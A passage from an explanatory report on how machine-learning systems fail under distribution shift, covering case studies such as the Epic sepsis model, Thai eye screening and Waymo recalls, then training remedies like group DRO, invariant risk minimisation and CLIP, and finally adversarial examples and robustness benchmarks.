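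Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds fairly answers the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

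Much of the gap in AUC may come from what each side counted as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. This resembles concept shift, except that the definition of sepsis had changed rather than the patients.

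The model may also have relied on a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, which predict sepsis well because a doctor who orders them often suspects it already, and by then a warning is of little use. The Michigan researchers later suspected that the model's data contained such traces of doctors' judgement, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Zech and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in X-rays, where a network might detect a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Unlike a hospital's metal token, these clues work almost everywhere, so a model that relies on them can pass a test at a new hospital and still be useless there. To expose this reliance, a test has to use only data recorded before treatment begins.

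Real differences between hospitals also affected the model's performance. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Testing the model on a hospital's own patients would have revealed poor performance before the alerts went live.

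Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review) and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after the change. The new model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site.

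The model transferred successfully to new patients, but all four health systems had tuned it first, so the study can't show how it would perform without tuning. The score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. At those thresholds, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis.

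Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study was also not designed to show whether the model saves lives. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

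### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also fail in use by giving no answer. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Google supplied 11 clinics there with a neural network for detecting this damage in photographs of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of nurses using the system and interviews with them.

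The network was more than 90 percent accurate in laboratory tests. Its designers had trained it on high-quality images and made it reject poor ones. Nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

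The change in light and image quality is covariate shift, since a dim photograph doesn't alter whether the eye is diseased. The system rejected such images instead of guessing, as safety researchers ask, but the rejections led to some needless trips for patients, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. A trial run on photographs taken by the clinics' own nurses would have revealed the rejections, provided that the testers counted them. Testing on stored photographs would not have revealed the slow internet. Beede (2020) writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, which avoided some of these trips.

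Clinics outside Thailand also produce retinal photographs that cannot be graded. In a comparison reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5 percent of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5 percent from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports better results from the same Thai programme. A deep-learning system tested on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, while specialists who reviewed the same images detected 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of patients without such disease. Google helped to fund the study, and a separate panel of retina specialists supplied the correct answers. Rejection rates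 in the programme ranged from 8 to 39 percent, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. A programme can therefore have both high accuracy and frequent rejections.

### Automated vehicles in unusual situations

Road failures are better documented than hospital failures. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, files defect reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which publishes them.

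On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed at a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit but drove in, and the water swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop after detecting a lane that may be too flooded to cross. By that description, the software detected the water but responded wrongly, so a better flood detector might not have helped.

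According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to update its maps and further restrict driving in bad weather. This narrows the cars' operational design domain but does not establish whether the software can handle a flood.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) covers a fault in Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights. The cars could drive on before the bus had finished its stop.

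In the third case, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in June 2026 after several of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is clearly a failure on an unfamiliar input. The second is a wrong choice between goals, which is closer to the badly specified objectives that safety researchers study.

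The problem recurred, and in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had barred the company's cars from the state's freeways days earlier, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

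The recall for the flood defect covered all 3,791 cars that ran the faulty software, whether or not they had driven into water. Every car in the fleet has the same software, so a flaw found in one is present in all of them.

The failures also have to be compared with how much the cars drive. Waymo told the Miami Herald that it provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 26 million a year at that pace. A failure that happened 100 times a year would then affect about one trip in 260,000. Comparing the cars with human drivers requires crashes per mile on similar roads, with crashes defined the same way for both, and neither trip totals nor recall counts provide this. Even a low average crash rate would reveal little about how the cars handle floods. That requires the share of encounters with flooded roads that end badly, and the recall notice doesn't give the number of encounters.

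### Gradual drift after deployment

A model can also pass a local test and get worse later because its surroundings change, even if the model itself stays the same. Hodge and colleagues mention camera mountings that wear out and begin to vibrate. In a hospital, new equipment could have a similar effect. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used X-ray machines from different makers, and a network built by Zech and colleagues distinguished the two departments' images without an error in 6,254 attempts. A model that had learned to rely on such differences could go wrong when the hospital replaced its machines.

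*Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* retested a trained network on a larger and more recent set of X-rays. Its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on standard images, and from 0.78 to 0.67 when it also had images processed to bring out soft tissue. By then many patients had been vaccinated, and the severity of the disease may have differed too. The researchers examined these factors along with age and sex, but concluded only that the model may not generalise well, so the passage of time isn't a proven cause of the decline.

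Similarly, an analysis by STAT, a health news site, found that the predictive value of Epic's first sepsis model had dropped significantly over the years, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*.

Drift is hard to measure in a working hospital because the model can influence the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a doubtful case can be recorded as sepsis and make the model look more accurate. An alert may also lead to early treatment that prevents the organ damage that defines sepsis, and then a useful warning is counted as a false alarm. Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their historical levels after the new model arrived. This suggests that alerts added few recorded cases,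 although prevented cases could have partly offset any increase.

### Which failures become public

Waymo owns every car it recalls and knows which software each one runs, and a robotaxi in a flood is easy to film. The law also requires a report, which NHTSA publishes. Medical software faces weaker rules. According to KFF Health News, a 2016 US law exempts many kinds from federal review, including health records and tools that help doctors make decisions. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI causes a patient to get the wrong care. A missed case of sepsis is also less visible than a stranded car, because patients die of sepsis even in hospitals without such software.

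Which medical failures get published depends largely on who has the data and a reason to publish. Researchers could expose the flaws in the Covid detectors within months because the X-rays were public and a striking failure makes a good paper. Epic's model was proprietary, so only a hospital that had bought it could test it. When the Michigan team began its work, hundreds of hospitals had installed the model and nobody had published an independent validation.

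## Trials of training methods meant to withstand shift

After a test or an accident exposes a failure, developers can try to train a model that avoids it. Ordinary training, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average loss on the training examples. This works badly when the data contain a shortcut. Researchers have tried changing the goal of training, retraining only part of the model and changing the data. Most of these remedies require information that a developer may not have.

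### Minimising the loss of the worst group

The standard test for many of these remedies is Waterbirds, a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures form four groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
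|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule based only on the background would be right on 95 percent of these pictures and wrong on every bird in the two mismatched groups.

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average loss with the worst loss over a set of possible distributions. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues used, group DRO, the set contains every possible mix of the groups. The loss on a mix is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mix consists entirely of the worst group. Training therefore looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

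min over θ of max over g of E[L(f(x), y) | group g].

If the groups in the earlier numerical example are formed from label and background, group DRO would select the true feature, because the background rule is wrong on every example in its worst group.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group, with a larger increase for a larger loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. This takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training.

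On its own, the new goal often made little difference. A large network can fit every training picture, which brings every group's loss close to zero, so minimising the worst group's loss is then little different from minimising the average. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the shortcut, group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1 percent on the worst group of the test set. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO scored 76.9 percent and ordinary training 60.0.

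Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large parameters, 10,000 times the usual size for Waterbirds, so that the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Networks trained the ordinary way fit the small groups poorly, and their worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 percent. Worst-group accuracy with group DRO rose to 84.6 percent. It reached 90.5 percent when the team also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term was meant to offset the networks' tendency to do worse on new pictures from small groups than on the training pictures.

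With the best settings for each method, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 97.0 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 63.7 percent, while group DRO had 93.5 and 91.4 percent. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it mostly reflects birds on matching backgrounds, where the background is a useful clue.

Upweighting, a simpler method that draws training examples equally often from each group, did nearly as well on Waterbirds, scoring 95.1 percent on average and 88.0 percent on the worst group. Most of the improvement on that dataset thus came from giving the rare groups more influence. Upweighting did not help on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another and can use words such as "never" as a shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy there was 64.8 percent, slightly below the 66.4 percent from ordinary training, while group DRO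 reached 77.7 percent.

### Looking for relations that hold everywhere

Group DRO requires someone to identify the shortcut first. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to discover which features are unreliable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with pictures of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. Suppose 80 percent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 percent in another. In the pooled pictures, grass is a good sign of a cow. Keeping the two sets separate reveals that the strength of this sign varies, while the animal's shape may be equally informative in both.

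The method needs training data divided into environments, such as countries or hospitals. It looks for a representation of the input, Φ, on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Solving that problem exactly is hard, so the practical version minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the loss in environment e, Φ now stands for the model's whole output, and λ sets the importance of invariance. The number w is a dummy that multiplies the output. If the loss in some environment would fall when w moved slightly away from 1, the slope there isn't zero and the model incurs a penalty. A model that relied on grass would need to be more confident in the second country than in the first, so it could not avoid the penalty in both.

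Arjovsky and colleagues tested their training method on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits labelled as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75 percent of the time. They then coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and 10 percent in the test.

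Ordinary training gave 87.4 percent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8 percent in the training environments and 66.9 percent in the test. A network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0 percent in the test, so invariant risk minimisation had removed most of the reliance on colour, even though nobody had specified colour as the problem.

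Coloured MNIST has only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed inputs that combine stable features with any number, d, of unstable ones, whose relation to the label varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each of E environments. If the input is a linear function of the features, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor when E is greater than d. Otherwise its solution relies on the unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the right one. Under these assumptions, data from three hospitals would be enough for two unstable features but not three.

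Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a guarantee for the linear case that required many environments. They considered this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

The result for non-linear models is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is a predictor that comes very close to minimising the penalised loss and acts almost exactly like the right predictor on the training data, but acts like an ordinarily trained model in any environment that is different enough. If the relation between the unstable features and the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem does not show that training will find this predictor, but it means that a low penalised loss does not guarantee good performance in a new environment, which the method was supposed to provide.

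### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, the task of learning from several sources of data and performing well on an unseen one. But they had tested these methods with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives under equal conditions, in a test suite called DomainBed. They used seven image datasets, each with several domains, and held out one domain at a time for testing. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

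The table gives average accuracy in the hidden domains for five of the nine methods. The columns differ in the data used to choose each method's settings. CORAL and MMD both train a network to represent all training domains similarly.

| Method | Familiar domains (%) | A held-out training domain (%) | The hidden domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
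| Group DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way the team chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets. On one set of pictures of household and office objects, it scored 67.5 percent against 65.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute these improvements to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning, and on one dataset to more training data. Some earlier claims of progress may therefore have rested on comparisons with weak versions of ordinary training.

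In the comparison, one of the alternatives, invariant risk minimisation, beat ordinary training on Coloured MNIST by 70.2 percent to 58.5 when the team chose the settings on the hidden domain. When the team chose them on familiar domains, the scores were 51.8 and 52.0. The method could produce a better model, but the team couldn't identify the settings that produced it from familiar data. A developer who has labelled data from the new domain can use it to choose the settings, but could also train on it.

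Group DRO's poor result in DomainBed is also compatible with its success on Waterbirds, because the groups were defined differently. DomainBed treated each whole domain as a group, while Waterbirds grouped examples by their combination of bird and background, which separates the examples where the shortcut fails. In six of DomainBed's seven datasets, changing the domain altered the pictures but probably not the relation between picture and label, so there was less for invariant risk minimisation to correct.

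Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone should expect a network that has seen no cartoons to be able to classify them, as some of the datasets require. In practice it would be easier to collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest images from different hospitals, or from self-driving cars in different cities, as more realistic tests.

### Retraining the last layer

Another response to these results is that ordinary training may already learn the right features but use them badly. An image classifier's last layer scores each label by taking a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers have computed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether those weights were the problem.

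Researchers trained networks on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8 percent on normal test pictures and 93.7 percent on the grey ones. When every training bird had a matching background, worst-group accuracy was only 38.4 percent on normal pictures but still 94.0 percent on grey ones. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5 percent, hardly better. The networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as if there had been no shortcut, but the background influenced their predictions more than the bird when the two disagreed.

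The remedy is therefore to discard the last layer after ordinary training, freeze the rest of the network and fit a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, the team drew this set from the validation data, the labelled examples that other methods use only to choose settings. They fitted the layer ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent.

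The next table shows the Waterbirds results. The 2019 rows come from Sagawa and colleagues. The 2022 row for ordinary training comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks started from a higher worst-group score. Just Train Twice trains one network to find the examples it gets wrong, then trains a second with more weight on those examples.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
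|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (2019) | None | 97.0 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary training (2022) | None | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| Upweighting (2019) | All training examples | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Just Train Twice | None | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO (2019) | All training examples | 93.5 | 91.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | 94.2 | 92.9 |

The gap of 1.5 points between the two best methods, group DRO and last-layer retraining, is too small to rank them. On MultiNLI, group DRO was ahead, 77.7 percent to 74.7 percent. The advantage of last-layer retraining is that it takes only minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a million images.

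The explanation doesn't hold for every network. The Waterbirds networks had trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may already have known the right features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained other networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half, as the shortcut, and a harder image below. The networks learned the harder image well when the digit matched the label 95 or 99 percent of the time. When the digit always matched and the harder image was a car or a truck, the networks lacked much of the information about the vehicle. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that a network can compute a useful feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. They fitted the new classifier to features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy significantly on several standard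 tests.

### Large and varied training data

The largest gain on natural shifts came from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and had not trained on ImageNet. It learned from 400 million images and their captions from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest match. It lost about 6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, half as much as most ImageNet models. Its effective robustness was also high on several other shifts, where years of work on training methods had brought little improvement.

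CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in classification, and the training objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart.

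To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with category labels. Both fell on roughly the same line, so the text added no effective robustness, and neither came near CLIP.

They then kept the varied images and removed most of the language. They trained a network on only the images from a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, then fine-tuned it on the 11 percent whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on shifted data. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

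Other tests ruled out the remaining explanations. Dataset size alone can't be the cause, since adding data from the same source doesn't raise effective robustness. Rewording the captions used for classification didn't help beyond what the change in ordinary accuracy would predict, and similar training objectives had little or no effect when the images came from ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the greater diversity of CLIP's training images explains nearly all of its robustness. Their experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters most. The reason is less clear, because the team compared a few collections that differ in many ways and didn't vary diversity by itself. The models they trained were also far less accurate than OpenAI's. Part of the gain may come from web images that resemble the test images.

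### How fine-tuning can lose the gain

Developers usually fine-tune a general model for their own task, which can make it less robust. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6 to 86.2 percent, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4 to 68.6 percent.

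Two fine-tuning runs that differed only in the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart on shifted data. This is another case of underspecification, and a developer who chose by ImageNet score could easily pick the fragile one.

The team's remedy is to average the model with its earlier self. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before fine-tuning and θ₁ for those after it, the new model uses

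(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

With α = 0.5, the averaged model's accuracy was 86.8 percent on ImageNet and 76.9 percent on the shifted sets, better than either original model on both. It takes no extra computation to run, because it is still a single network. Averaging two networks trained separately from random starting points produces a useless network. Averaging works here, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and accuracy stays high for the weights in between.

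The method also helped on specialised data. It raised performance over ordinary fine-tuning by 6.2 points on WILDS photographs from automatic cameras in new places, and by 3.5 points on the satellite images. Without fine-tuning, CLIP was less than 30 percent accurate on these shifts, so training on varied web data was not enough and it still needed examples of the task.

### Altering images and adapting in use

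Developers who can't collect more varied data can create some variety themselves. Data augmentation alters training images, such as by cropping or recolouring them, while keeping the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features, since a network that sees the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. Augmentation helps if the alterations remove a shortcut the network would otherwise use, but does harm if they remove something the task needs.

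One such method repaints training pictures so that texture is no longer a useful cue. Kirichenko and colleagues report that adding repainted pictures to the normal ones raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8 to 45.7 percent, but lowered it on ordinary images from 76.0 to 74.6 percent. Retraining only the last layer on the same mixture raised ImageNet-C accuracy to just 40.7 percent. So for noise and blur, reweighting existing features helps little, and the network has to learn different ones.

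Test-time adaptation adjusts a model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. A simple form shifts the model's features so that their average matches the average in training. Suppose a classifier uses one measurement, which averages +1 in diseased patients and −1 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. It classifies every patient above zero as diseased. With equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, it is right 84 percent of the time. If a new scanner adds 1 to every measurement, accuracy falls to 74 percent. Subtracting the new average from each measurement restores accuracy to 84 percent and requires no labels.

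The same step does harm when something else has changed. If the scanner stays the same but 90 percent of the patients are now diseased, the average measurement rises to 0.8, and subtracting it lowers accuracy from 84 to 62 percent. The adaptation depends on a correct assumption about what changed, and the average of the unlabelled measurements isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### What developers have to know beforehand

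Tamang and colleagues sort the remedies for covariate shift by the data they need from the new setting. Transfer learning uses labelled examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. Domain generalisation methods failed to beat ordinary training in DomainBed.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining need no data from the new setting, but someone has to know the shortcut and label examples by it. Even methods that fit the model without group labels, such as Just Train Twice, normally use them to choose hyperparameters. A later variant of last-layer retraining reduces this need by giving more weight to held-out examples on which the network has a high loss, instead of balancing the groups.

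Group labels are also of limited use when there are several shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups then become very small and no longer represent the variety within them. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds appear on land. If a second, independent shortcut also matched the label 95 percent of the time, only about three waterbirds would contradict both. The rare group can also look different after deployment than it did in the few training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) built new versions of Waterbirds and CelebA for this case. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues defined it, protects against changes in the groups' proportions but not against changes within the groups.

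Recent studies still compare new methods with group DRO and last-layer retraining. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than last-layer retraining, with fairly stable results across datasets. It probably did better because it adjusts the whole network and learns from all the training data. The 2022 comparison may have disagreed partly because last-layer retraining fitted its weights to validation data that group DRO used only for choosing settings, whereas the 2026 study gave both methods the same number of minority examples. On one artificial dataset in the 2026 study, group DRO corrected about half of the minority examples but lost accuracy on the majority.

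*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that a newer method, which changes how a network represents the groups, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. The researchers chose the best version of every method by its worst-group accuracy, so this result also depended on group labels.

Success on Waterbirds and CelebA is weak evidence that these methods would help the large models of 2026, which learn from images and text together. There is clear evidence that one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, benefits from a simpler remedy. In the leaf tests by Mooraj and colleagues, adding labelled field pictures to the training data recovered most of the performance it had lost in the field.

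## Deliberately hostile inputs: attacks, defences and guarantees

Waterbirds and DomainBed test training methods on shifts that nobody designed to defeat a particular model. An attacker, however, can study a model and then choose an input on which it fails. Tests against attackers therefore provide a different kind of evidence from tests on random samples.

A developer cannot prove that small changes to a picture will never alter a classifier's answer by pointing to failed attacks, however many there are, because a single successful one would refute the claim. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 brightness values on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value can move up or down by as many as 8 levels, the picture has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. Testing 10,000 of them at random without finding an error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that at most about 0.03 percent of all the versions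 cause errors. This result is reassuring about accidental changes, but it does not rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one version that causes an error.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, draw the same conclusion about defences. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack didn't work. A model's measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst possible changes, and a stronger attack may lower that limit.

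### How small changes fool a network

An adversarial example is an adversarial input made by changing a normal one, usually so slightly that people don't notice. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, an ordinarily trained network correctly classifies 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures. When an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 8 levels, its accuracy falls to 0.0 percent.

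An attacker with access to the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, then change every value in the harmful direction. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. If a network's score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with weights of equal size, coordinated changes would move the score about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as random changes of the same size typically do, because random changes mostly cancel out. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under attack.

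### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the attack part of training. Their method looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)],

where δ is a change to the picture and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Group DRO has a similar structure, but its inner step looks for the worst group, while this one looks for the worst change to each picture.

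The inner step starts from a random change to the picture and adjusts it several times to raise the loss, trimming it whenever it exceeds the limit. The outer step then adjusts the network to lower its loss on the altered pictures. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained on pictures from a cruder, one-step attack overfitted to the narrow range of pictures that attack produced and had no resistance to attacks with more steps.

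The method depends on the inner step finding changes that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues could not check this directly, so they restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches would not find much worse changes, but it doesn't rule out a few that such searches rarely reach.

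On CIFAR-10, the network trained against attacks classified 45.8 percent of pictures correctly under the strongest attack. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent after ordinary training. Small networks did worse, and some that could learn the ordinary task gave the same answer for every picture when trained against a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues explain that a network must classify each picture and all its slightly altered versions the same way, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

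### Scores since 2017

RobustBench tests published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lists a lower score if someone finds a more effective attack. The best model on its CIFAR-10 list in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). All the scores below are for attacks that make changes of up to 8 levels.

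| Model | Ordinary pictures (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry from 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Accuracy under attack rose by more than 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2021, but by only about 7 over the next three years. Defended classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended ones, which score close to 100 percent on CIFAR-10, but the gap has shrunk.

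These gains required far more data and computing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial pictures, compared with the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. They also estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computing.

Curves fitted to the results of many training runs predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent. They also implied that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. That estimate is rough, because it extends the curves to about a billion times the computing used for the study's best model. It also assumes existing methods, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

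In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the attacked pictures at only about 90 percent, because some no longer matched their labels. Part of the gap between the model's 73.71 percent and 100 percent is therefore a fault of the test, but the model is still well behind people.

### Defences that failed

More than 3,000 papers have been written on adversarial robustness, but it is still unclear which approaches really work, according to the RobustBench website. One reason is that researchers have often tested their own defences with weak attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that when a large study re-tested published defences with AutoAttack, almost all the robustness scores were lower than in the original publications.

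Cohen and colleagues write that most defences without a mathematical guarantee later failed against stronger attacks. They cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard, five correctly classify less than 8 percent of attacked pictures. Four of them score below 2 percent, hardly better than no defence. AutoAttack was sometimes too weak, and further attacks lowered the scores of 16 models, four of them by more than two percentage points. One model would have taken first place with its AutoAttack score of 75.28 percent, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10 percent.

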